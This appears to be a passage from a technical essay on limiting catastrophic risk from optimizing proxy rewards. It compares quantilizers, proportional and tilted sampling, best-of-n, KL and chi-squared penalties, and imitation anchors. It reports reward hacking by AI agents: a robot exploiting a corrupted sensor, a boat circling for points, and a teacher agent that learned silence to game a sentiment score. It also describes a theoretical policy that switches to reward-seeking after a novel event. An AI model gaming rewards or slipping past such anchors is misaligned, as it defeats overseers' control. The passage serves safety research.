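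- Taking the best-looking option 40% of the time and sampling as usual otherwise raises the chance of catastrophe from 31% to 58%.
- Discarding options below the 93rd percentile of predicted reward, which here removes the idle plans, raises it to 43%.
- Discarding options with less than 98.58% of the highest predicted reward raises it to 100%.

These methods work well for molecules. In one task, they raised average reward from 0.78 for a standard GFlowNet to between 0.95 and 0.97, while the molecules remained about as varied. *QGFN* already used an exponent of 32 for this task, and greedier sampling still increased the reward. A designer who relied on plain proportional sampling for safety would face the same pressure to make it more selective.

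That pressure already applies to systems that take actions. *SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) trains a language model to direct another model through tasks such as online shopping and software repair. Training aims to make the probability of each complete sequence of actions proportional to (R + ε)^β, where R measures success at the task, ε is a small constant, and β is at least 1 in every reported experiment. On a benchmark of real software faults, the system fixed 52%, compared with 41% when it was trained with a standard reward-maximizing method instead. The rewards measure things like correct answers and passed tests, so a harmful sequence that completes the task scores as well as a harmless one.

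### Quantilizing from the uniform distribution

A quantilizer can also use the uniform distribution as its γ. In the running example with q = 0.01, it draws from the top 100 plans, which are the ten catastrophic and 90 excellent ones. Its chance of catastrophe is 10%, compared with 1% when it uses the trusted distribution. A proportional sampler with capped rewards and a very high exponent has the same 10% chance, because it also chooses evenly among those 100 plans.

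The fixed q still helps against extreme scores. If the catastrophic plans scored 1,000 each instead of 100, this quantilizer's risk would stay at 10%, while the plain proportional sampler's would rise from 31% to 82%. But a fixed q doesn't help if the list contains many variants of the catastrophic plans. With ten versions of each, the top 1% of the list would consist almost entirely of catastrophic plans, and the quantilizer's risk would rise to 99%.

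*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a guarantee for an agent of this kind, but first shows that no agent has a useful one without some assumption about the errors. In its example, a house robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. For every possible world, there is another in which the robot observes the same rewards but each true reward r is 1 − r instead, so no agent can do well in both. Every agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent, where loss is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

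The guarantee assumes that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward may be false. It also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful: at most 10% of states have a true reward below 0.1, at most half have one below 0.5, and so on up to 1.

The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least h, picks one at random and stays there. The list contains at least a fraction 1 − h of all states, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − h). Every other state on the list is worth at least h. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

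h × (1 − f/(1 − h))

This is largest when h = 1 − √f, which gives a guarantee of (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent gets at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1, and it settles in a corrupt state at most 3.2% of the time.

The assumptions Everitt and colleagues made also limit the risk of a sampler that chooses states in proportion to reward, though they did not analyse one. If good states are as plentiful as they assume, the average true reward is at least 1/2. Each corrupt state has an observed reward of at most 1, so corrupt states account for at most a fraction 2f of the total reward. With f = 0.1%, the sampler picks a corrupt state at most 0.2% of the time, a stronger guarantee than the quantilizing agent's 3.2%. But it performs worse because it often picks mediocre states. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it averages only about 0.67.

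So a proportional sampler can be reasonably safe without a trusted distribution if rewards have a known limit and good options are common. In the running example, the share of catastrophic plans is also 0.1%, but only 1% of plans score 5 or more, and the catastrophic ones score 20 times as much as the best of the other plans.

The paper also tested its agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward from these runs, except in the last row, which is calculated for a sampler that picks one tile with probability proportional to its observed reward and stays there.

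| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing agent, h = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing agent, h = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing agent, h = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Proportional choice of tile (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Q-learning, a standard method that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, got stuck on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions more randomly, also spent most of its time there. The quantilizing agent did much better when there were several goal tiles. It achieved close to 0.72, the average for an even choice among four goal tiles and the corrupt one. With a single goal tile, all three versions fell short of 0.45, the average for an even choice. Results varied widely between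 runs.

How well this works outside a grid depends on how much the proxy overrates the bad options and how many good ones there are. Everitt and colleagues note that in the boat race described earlier, driving in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent that gave up about 20% of its score could choose from many winning strategies. A plain proportional sampler would choose the circling strategy only 1.2 times as often as any one winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues expect a bigger difference in score when an agent takes control of its own reward signal, though the action sequences that achieve this may be rare.

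### What would make an unanchored sampler safe

Designers could try to control three quantities in the bound: the highest reward, the number of catastrophic plans, and the reward those plans receive.

Capping the reward is the easiest of these. In the running example, a cap of 5 reduces the catastrophic plans' total reward from 1,000 to 50 and the chance of catastrophe to 50/2,300, or about 2%. It leaves the harmless plans' rewards unchanged, but only because the designers happened to set it at the best harmless plans' score. A cap of 20 would leave the risk at 8%. A cap of 1 would reduce it to 0.5%, but the sampler would then choose an excellent plan less than 5% of the time. Even with the ideal cap of 5, 39% of draws are idle plans. A cap also can't make good plans more common, so it doesn't help with a task where almost every plan scores zero.

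The risk would also be low if there were very few catastrophic plans. The harmless plans in the example have a total reward of 2,250, so to keep the risk below 0.1%, the catastrophic plans could have a total reward of only about 2.25. A single catastrophic plan with a reward of 5 would exceed that limit. For a realistic task, nobody knows how to count the catastrophic plans, and the count would depend on how the designers had encoded them.

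If the reward is zero for every catastrophic plan, the sampler never chooses one, however many there are. This requires a reward that distinguishes catastrophic plans from others, and the proxy was dangerous because it didn't. A separate check could set the reward to zero for plans it identifies as catastrophic, but it would have to miss very few. If it caught nine of the ten catastrophic plans in the example, the remaining one would still come up in about 4% of draws.

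Training can also give zero-reward objects some chance of being sampled. GFlowNet losses use the logarithm of the reward, which is undefined at zero. Bengio and colleagues therefore require positive rewards and suggest removing the steps that lead to zero-reward objects, which keeps the probability of those objects at zero. They also add a small constant inside the loss, but this doesn't change the distribution that the network is trained to match. Zhang and colleagues instead add a constant ε to the reward itself, so even a sequence of actions with zero reward has some chance of being chosen.

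This hardly matters when there are few catastrophic plans. If the ten in the example had a reward of zero, adding 0.01 to every reward would give them a combined probability of about 0.004%. If there were a million of them, their combined probability would be 81%. Plans with the lowest possible reward can never have a combined probability greater than their share of all plans, so the limit on the risk is once again the uniform distribution's chance of catastrophe.

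Squaring the smoothed rewards reduces the risk from 81% to about 3%, because the catastrophic plans now have the lowest scores. But squaring the original rewards, which overrated those plans, raised the risk from 31% to 97%. So choosing a safe exponent requires knowing whether the proxy scores catastrophic plans too high.

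## Does reweighting a trusted distribution restore the bound?

A proportional sampler regains a useful bound on catastrophe if it starts from a trusted reference distribution γ and its reward has a known upper limit. It then chooses plan x in proportion to γ(x)R(x) rather than R(x) alone. A plan needs both a good score and a reasonable probability under γ to be likely to be chosen, and a plan with zero probability under γ is never chosen.

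### The density-ratio limit

Write E_γ[R] for the average reward of a plan drawn from γ. The tilted sampler, as this rule may be called, gives plan x the probability

π(x) = γ(x)R(x)/E_γ[R]

Dividing by γ(x) gives the density ratio, R(x)/E_γ[R], which can't exceed R_max/E_γ[R]. Adding up over the catastrophic plans,

P(catastrophe) ≤ γ(catastrophe) × R_max/E_γ[R]

The ratio R_max/E_γ[R] limits expected cost in the same way that 1/q does for a quantilizer. When γ is uniform, the bound reduces to the one for a sampler with no trusted reference.

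In the running example with 10,000 plans, the average reward under γ is 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.2495 + 0.01 = 0.7595. The density ratio is at most 100/0.7595, or about 132, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.0001 × 132, or about 1.3%, compared with 31% without γ.

Starting from γ also fixes two faults of the plain sampler. If someone lists each catastrophic plan in ten wordings, γ splits the plan's probability among them and the risk stays at 1.3%. If the human operators become so careful that γ(catastrophe) falls to one in a billion, the tilted sampler's risk also falls, to about one in 7.5 million.

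The quantilizer still achieves a higher average proxy reward at the same risk. With q = 0.0076, it matches the tilted sampler's largest density ratio of 132 and its 1.3% chance of catastrophe, but its average proxy reward is about 6.3, against 3.6 for the tilted sampler. Taylor's optimality theorem predicts such a gap, because two thirds of the tilted sampler's draws are idle and ordinary plans, whose density ratios are far below the permitted 132. The tilted sampler does, however, keep proportional sampling's smoothness under small errors in the scores.

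A more serious weakness is that designers don't set the ratio limit directly. If the catastrophic plans scored 1,000 each instead of 100, the tilted sampler would choose one 12% of the time, and at 10,000 it would choose one 57% of the time. The quantilizer would stay at 1.3% in both cases.

Capping the reward removes most of this difference. With a cap of 5, the ratio limit falls to 6.7 and the chance of catastrophe to 0.07%. The average reward is then 2.27, compared with 2.33 for a quantilizer with the same ratio limit.

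Rejection sampling, the usual way to draw from a tilted distribution, applies such a cap automatically. The system draws a plan x from γ, accepts it with probability R(x)/M, and otherwise tries again. If M is the highest possible reward, the accepted plans follow the tilted distribution exactly. If a plan scores above M, the system always accepts it, as though its reward were M, so a designer who underestimates the highest reward gets a more cautious sampler than planned. The average number of draws needed to accept a plan is M divided by the average capped reward. This is also the limit on the density ratio, so designers can estimate the limit by counting draws.

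### Conditioning on success

Suppose the reward is 1 for a plan that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Then R_max is 1, E_γ[R] is the probability that a plan drawn from γ succeeds, and the bound becomes

P(catastrophe given success) ≤ γ(catastrophe)/γ(success)

If γ produces a catastrophe once in a million draws and a success once in ten, a successful plan has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic. If γ succeeds only once in 10,000 draws, the limit rises to 1%. At one success in a million, it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Harder goals therefore weaken the guarantee even when γ stays equally safe. The bound is exact if every catastrophic plan succeeds, and too pessimistic if most of them fail.

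With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted sampler is equivalent to a quantilizer with q = γ(success), because both draw from γ's successful plans in their original proportions. The choice between them matters only when some successes score higher than others. If R(x) is instead the plan's probability of success, they can differ, but γ(success) is still the overall chance that a draw from γ succeeds, and the bound doesn't change.

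In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention the easy case of a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise talk as usual. Its designers can give every text containing a curse a probability of zero and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If 99% of the original system's output was clean, no text becomes more than about 1.01 times as likely. Filtering sacrifices almost no safety if outputs from γ nearly always pass the filter, but it can sacrifice all of it if they almost never do.

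### Best-of-n sampling

A system that keeps drawing plans until one succeeds may need a very large number of draws. Best-of-n sampling sets the number in advance. The system draws n plans from γ, scores them and outputs the highest-scoring one.

Its density ratio is at most n. The system can output plan x only if x is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most nγ(x). For the same reason, the chance of a catastrophe is at most the chance of drawing any catastrophic plan:

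P(catastrophe) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ(catastrophe))ⁿ ≤ nγ(catastrophe)

The bound holds for every possible reward, including one with no upper limit, because a plan with an enormous score can be chosen only if it is among the draws. Designers choose n, the number of draws, just as they choose q for a quantilizer.

In the running example, best-of-100 picks a catastrophic plan 1.0% of the time and an excellent one 98.4% of the time, compared with 1% and 99% for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. Best-of-n gets this close without anyone having to find the cut-off for the top 1% of γ. As n grows, it becomes dangerous in the same way, and with n = 10,000 it picks a catastrophic plan 63% of the time.

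*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) also studies soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with its score. The output must still be one of the n draws, so the same limit of n applies.

### What a KL penalty produces

Developers of language models mostly use a different anchor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL divergence as the most popular penalty, used in most implementations as of 2026.

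Let U(x) be the score, which may be negative here, and let β set the strength of the penalty. (This β is not the reward exponent of the same name.) Training maximizes

Σ π(x)U(x) − β KL(π‖γ)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), where π*(x) = γ(x)e^(U(x)/β)/Z

and Z is the total that makes π* sum to 1. The second term is zero only when π equals π*, so the best possible policy is π* itself. It is a tilted sampler whose reward is R(x) = e^(U(x)/β).

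Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with γ as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence. Their interpretation distinguishes defining the wrong target distribution from failing to train a model that matches a good one. A density-ratio limit calculated for π* protects people from a trained model only if the model comes close to π*.

The density ratio of π* is at most e^(U_max/β) if scores lie between 0 and U_max, but it has no upper limit if scores have none. Even when scores are limited, the bound weakens quickly as β falls because it is exponential in 1/β. In the running example, with the proxy reward as U, lowering β from 20 to 10 raises e^(U_max/β) from 148 to about 22,000 and the chance of catastrophe from 1.4% to 67%. At β = 5, the chance is over 99.99%.

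The next table sets each rule so that it has about the same risk.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of an excellent plan | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ alone | 0.01% | 5% | 0.76 |
| KL penalty, β = 20.3 | 1.3% | 6% | 2.1 |
| Tilted sampler, γ(x)R(x) | 1.3% | 33% | 3.6 |
| Best-of-132 | 1.3% | 98.6% | 6.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.0076 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 6.3 |

The KL penalty performs worst here because its exponential weight grows far more between scores of 5 and 100 than between scores of 1 and 5. Its risk is 130 times γ's, yet it is hardly more likely to produce an excellent plan. It would do much better if the scores were closer together.

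Developers can arrange this by replacing each plan's score with its percentile under γ, written as a number from 0 to 1. With β = 0.01, the density ratio then stays below about 100, however extreme the original scores were. In the running example, percentiles would give a 1.0% chance of catastrophe and a 98% chance of an excellent plan. Khalaf and colleagues found that when scores are spread evenly, a simple sampling method nearly reproduces the KL-penalized optimum. The method draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, samples that many candidates, and keeps the best. For the same average score, the two methods' KL divergences from γ differ by at most 0.007 nats.

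### A KL cap is not a ratio cap

Some developers adjust the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. How much protection such a cap gives depends on what it permits in the worst case. The cheapest way, in nats, to raise the total probability of the catastrophic plans from g to p is to scale all of them up by the same factor and all the other plans down by another. This costs

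p ln(p/g) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − g))

With g = 0.0001 and p = 0.1, the required KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(1,000) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999), or about 0.6 nats. A KL cap of 0.6 nats therefore permits a 10% chance of catastrophe, a thousand times γ's risk. Capping the largest density ratio at e^0.6, or 1.82, permits only a 0.018% chance.

The average density ratio, weighted by the new rule's probabilities, lies between these two measures. The table gives the highest chance of catastrophe that each kind of cap allows when γ(catastrophe) is 0.0001. The caps on the average and largest ratios apply to their logarithms, so all three caps are in nats.

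| Cap, in nats | KL divergence | Average density ratio | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.010% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.018% |
| 3.6 | 47% | 6% | 0.37% |
| 9.21 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Best-of-100 can have a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from γ, yet its risk stays below 1% because its largest density ratio is 100. An arbitrary rule with the same KL divergence could cause a catastrophe almost half the time. People can therefore infer little about safety from a reported KL divergence unless they also know which rule produced it.

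A safer γ also helps much less under a KL cap. If γ(catastrophe) falls from 1 in 10,000 to one in a billion, a cap of 0.6 nats still permits a 3.7% chance of catastrophe. Making γ 100,000 times safer reduces the permitted risk by less than a factor of three, because the KL divergence depends on γ(catastrophe) only through its logarithm. Under a cap on the largest ratio, the permitted risk would fall by a factor of 100,000.

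A cap permits these outcomes, but whether a system reaches them depends on its scores. If the catastrophic plans score highest, the system comes very close to them. In the running example with β = 20, the optimal policy lies 0.057 nats from γ and causes a catastrophe 1.41% of the time, while the maximum for any policy at that distance is about 1.44%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail no matter how strict it is. They write the proxy score as true value plus error, U = V + X, and ask how quickly large scores become rare under γ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

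Their first theorem shows that if γ's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ at the same time. The proof raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. These outputs then add at least about c to the average score, while the KL divergence shrinks as t grows.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ under γ, and let c = 10. For t = 1,000, the policy raises this probability from one in a billion to 1 in 100, and its KL divergence from γ is about 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. The density ratio grows from ten million to ten trillion, so a cap below ten million would rule out both policies.

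If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average score.

In the heavy-tailed result called catastrophic Goodhart, "catastrophic" means that the policy fails to improve on γ. The policy behaves almost exactly like γ except for rare outputs with extremely high scores, so its proxy reward becomes very large while its true value stays close to γ's. Whether those rare outputs do harm is a separate question.

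A reassuring theorem covers light-tailed errors. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

A quantilizer doesn't fully escape the heavy-tailed problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold for draws from γ keeps rising, their average true value eventually falls back to γ's own average. The quantilizer's cost bound still holds, but the extra risk it permits then brings no gain in average true value over γ.

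#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a real γ.

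Random draws seldom reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Suppose a policy copies Llama 99% of the time and otherwise outputs the best sequence they found. That sequence is so improbable under Llama that the policy's KL divergence from Llama is 13.35 nats, yet its average score is only about 0.02 higher, so the KL penalty would have worked well against this particular exploit.

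These measurements don't settle the matter, because the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The reassuring theorem also requires error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. They give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but it can be large when true value lies between −1 and 1 and is always zero otherwise. Every distribution involved is light-tailed, yet selecting for ever higher scores still drives average true value to zero, because only mediocre outputs can have large errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why true quality fell under strong optimization in earlier experiments, even though reward models look light-tailed.

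The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Training on a penalized objective may instead lead to policies that move far from γ and gain true value. Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap. They argue that once the average score is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay within the cap by letting its ordinary quality decline.

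A bounded reward prevents the problem, but it can also erase important differences between outcomes. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Caps are better suited to rewards that are only proxies for something else.

### Penalties that limit the density ratio

If a KL penalty is too weak because it averages logarithms, designers can penalize the average density ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence does this because it equals half the amount by which the average ratio exceeds one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that combining it with the KL penalty limits the density ratio to about 1 + R_max/β, compared with e^(R_max/β) for the KL penalty alone. With R_max/β = 10, that is 11 instead of about 22,000. Their method for training on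 human preferences changes one line of direct preference optimization, a standard algorithm.

The best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty is a proportional sampler. It gives plan x the probability

γ(x) × max(0, R(x) − λ)/β

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It subtracts λ from every reward, discards the plans that fall below zero, and samples the rest in proportion to what remains. If β equals E_γ[R], then λ is zero and the policy is exactly the tilted sampler, γ(x)R(x)/E_γ[R]. Proportional sampling from a trusted distribution therefore has a justification of its own, as the best way to raise the proxy reward when each increase in the average density ratio carries a fixed price.

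Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, solved the same problem for caps on the Rényi divergence, the family of measures, mentioned earlier, that runs from the KL divergence (order α = 1) to the logarithm of the largest density ratio (α infinite). At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average density ratio. Unless the cap is loose enough to allow only top-scoring plans, the best policy multiplies γ(x) by

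max(0, R(x) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

and rescales, where t is a threshold that depends on the cap. At α = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives proportional sampling with a shifted zero. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so all the plans above the threshold get nearly equal weight relative to γ. In the limit the policy is a quantilizer. The two rules are thus members of one family, and they differ in how heavily they penalize large density ratios.

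Zhang and colleagues also proved that a Rényi cap of any order above 1 limits how far the average score can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, while a KL cap does not. The class includes tails that fall like e^(−√t), but not the 1/t³ tail used above. The theorem limits inflation of the proxy but doesn't guarantee any gain in true value. In experiments, they artificially added heavy tails to reward models and attacked the models with chosen tokens. In both settings, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

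For systems that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to the states a policy visits and the actions it takes in them, rather than to its actions one step at a time. This gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In several environments built to invite reward hacking, penalties on both states and actions led to better true reward than penalties on actions alone, and the chi-squared version often did better than the KL version. The bound depends on r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required penalty strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A perfect proxy needs no penalty, and one with a correlation of 0.88 needs a strength of about 0.47σ. Designers have to know r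 or a lower bound on it, but they can't measure r without access to the true reward.

### Choosing how hard to select

A limit on the density ratio bounds how bad the outcome can be, but it doesn't determine which setting works best. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed this question for best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* More draws make it likelier that the candidates include a good answer, but also that the reward model overrates a bad one enough for it to be chosen. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the scores under γ, the loss from those errors can grow as fast as ε√n. They propose rejection sampling from the chi-squared optimum, where extra draws only bring the sample closer to the target distribution. This takes roughly R_max/β draws, while sampling from the KL-penalized optimum can take e^(R_max/β).

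They tested both methods on school mathematics problems with the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model alone, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. The stronger penalty helps when the proxy is poor and loses little accuracy when it is good. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-n accuracy on these problems rises and then falls as the number of draws grows, while a version that selects more pessimistically improves steadily.

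*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the penalty for each prompt, using the sampled scores to estimate how common high scores are. If they are rare, the method reweights almost exponentially to avoid missing an outstanding answer. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves towards proportional reweighting, because differences between those scores are more likely to be errors. In tests with up to 1,024 draws, it reached higher true reward than fixed proportional reweighting and avoided the decline that best-of-n shows at large numbers of draws. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws.

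Khalaf and colleagues instead look for the point at which to stop strengthening selection. They prove that, under common conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Developers can therefore score a sample of outputs with both the proxy and a trusted measure of true reward, and solve for the best n or the best penalty. In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only about the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses. Tuning soft best-of-n this way gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

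This calibration works for errors common enough to show up in the sample. In the running example, 1,000 draws from γ would contain no catastrophic plan about 90% of the time, and the calibration would then lead designers to select as hard as possible. To protect against plans that rare, designers have to set n, q or the reward cap in advance, using an estimate of γ(catastrophe) from another source.

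## Does the bound survive a learned reference and repeated decisions?

The bounds for quantilizers and tilted samplers assume that designers can draw from a trusted distribution γ and that the system chooses a plan only once. In practice, designers usually draw from a model trained to imitate trusted people, and the system usually makes repeated decisions.

### Imitating trusted people

Write γ′ for the imitator's distribution over plans. With γ′ in place of γ, the quantilizer's bound becomes

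P(catastrophe) ≤ γ′(catastrophe)/q

The bound no longer includes the probability that the people themselves would cause a catastrophe. In the running example with 10,000 plans, people choose a catastrophic plan 1 time in 10,000. Suppose the imitator assigns this a probability of 1 in 1,000 and is otherwise accurate. The risk from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 rises from 1% to 10%, and the risk from the tilted sampler rises from 1.3% to about 12%. If the people became far more careful, neither risk would fall unless the imitator's estimate also fell.

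The plain proportional sampler doesn't use a reference, so errors in a learned reference can't affect it. Its 31% risk doesn't depend on γ, but it also has no guaranteed bound on that risk.

Ordinary training does little to correct this kind of error. A language model is trained to reduce KL(γ‖γ′), which averages over what people do. This divergence rises sharply when the model gives far too little probability to something people often do, but barely rises when it gives a little probability to something they never do. The tenfold error above adds only about 0.0007 nats.

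When the reference is a learned imitator of people, a KL anchor limits the final system's divergence from the imitator, not from the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this divergence and the people's divergence from the imitator can both be tiny while the system's divergence from the people is infinite. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. The people's divergence from the imitator, KL(γ‖γ′), is then about 0.001 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

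Density ratios are easier to combine because they multiply. For any plan, the agent's density ratio relative to the people is its ratio relative to the imitator multiplied by the imitator's ratio relative to the people. A quantilizer limits the first factor to 1/q, but ordinary training does not limit the second.

### Events that have never happened before

An imitator has the least evidence about what people would do in new situations, and Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer can exploit this. Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This imitator assigns a prior probability to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, halving it for each extra bit in the hypothesis's program, and updates on what people actually do.

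Suppose a simple event happens for the first time, such as the date reaching 1 January 2030. For every program that fits people's past behaviour, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until the event and then pursues the system's reward as effectively as possible. Earlier data can't be evidence for one program over the other. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the imitator must give at least 2^−Δ of its probability to a switch of this kind.

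A policy with nearly the highest possible expected reward therefore lies within about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) of the imitator. Δ covers the code for a planner and descriptions of the reward, the event and the target value. It doesn't depend on how long the policy keeps acting afterwards or on how safely the people behaved.

The argument also applies to density ratios, because the imitator gives every course of action after the event at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the switched policy gives it. If Δ were 20, the imitator might give the switch a probability of about 1 in 1,000,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this to 1 in 10,000, and one with q = 2^−20 could switch every time.

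More training data helps very little. As more events happen, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest event that was new to you last month with the simplest that was new to you in your second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

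The theorem is weaker when the cap is tight. Even 125 bytes of extra code is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, which is far over the limit for a system allowed to move only 20 nats from the imitator. No computer can run the ideal imitator either, so experiments are needed to find out whether a real language model gives simple behaviour enough probability for an optimizer to exploit.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of plans. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the imitator is perfect. In the running example, a cap of 0.1 would let an optimizer move 10 percentage points of probability to the catastrophic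 plans. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any plan that has zero probability under the reference.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the untuned base model, which also served as the reference distribution. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

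The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had earned much less reward than the others.

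The agents learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student tended to send an empty reply, which the scoring model rated as neutral and rewarded with 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish this pattern, and staying silent after that used very little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the transcript. With 10 nats, the agent's budget was too small for the change in spacing, and it stayed silent less reliably, but it still used nearly all its budget on silence.

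GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won, in the order the sides are named.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
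| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to always do something that the reference does in only one of every e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. If they're right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them.

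The harm here was mild, and the experiment left one step of the theory untested. The theorem's planner would be simple because it earns close to the highest reward. Silence probably earns close to that reward too, but it is simple for a different reason. The experiment still supports the claim that an optimizer can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show.

A quantilizer with a moderate q would be harder to steer this far. If the base model gave persistent silence a probability of 1 in 22,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce it at most 0.5% of the time.

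In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compares the result to adversarial images, where a small change fools a classifier. The commenter suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal, but doubts that this is straightforward, since an odd conversation may still have a probable summary.

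### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives an action no more probability than the people it imitates would. The imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), does this by taking the most pessimistic of several plausible models.

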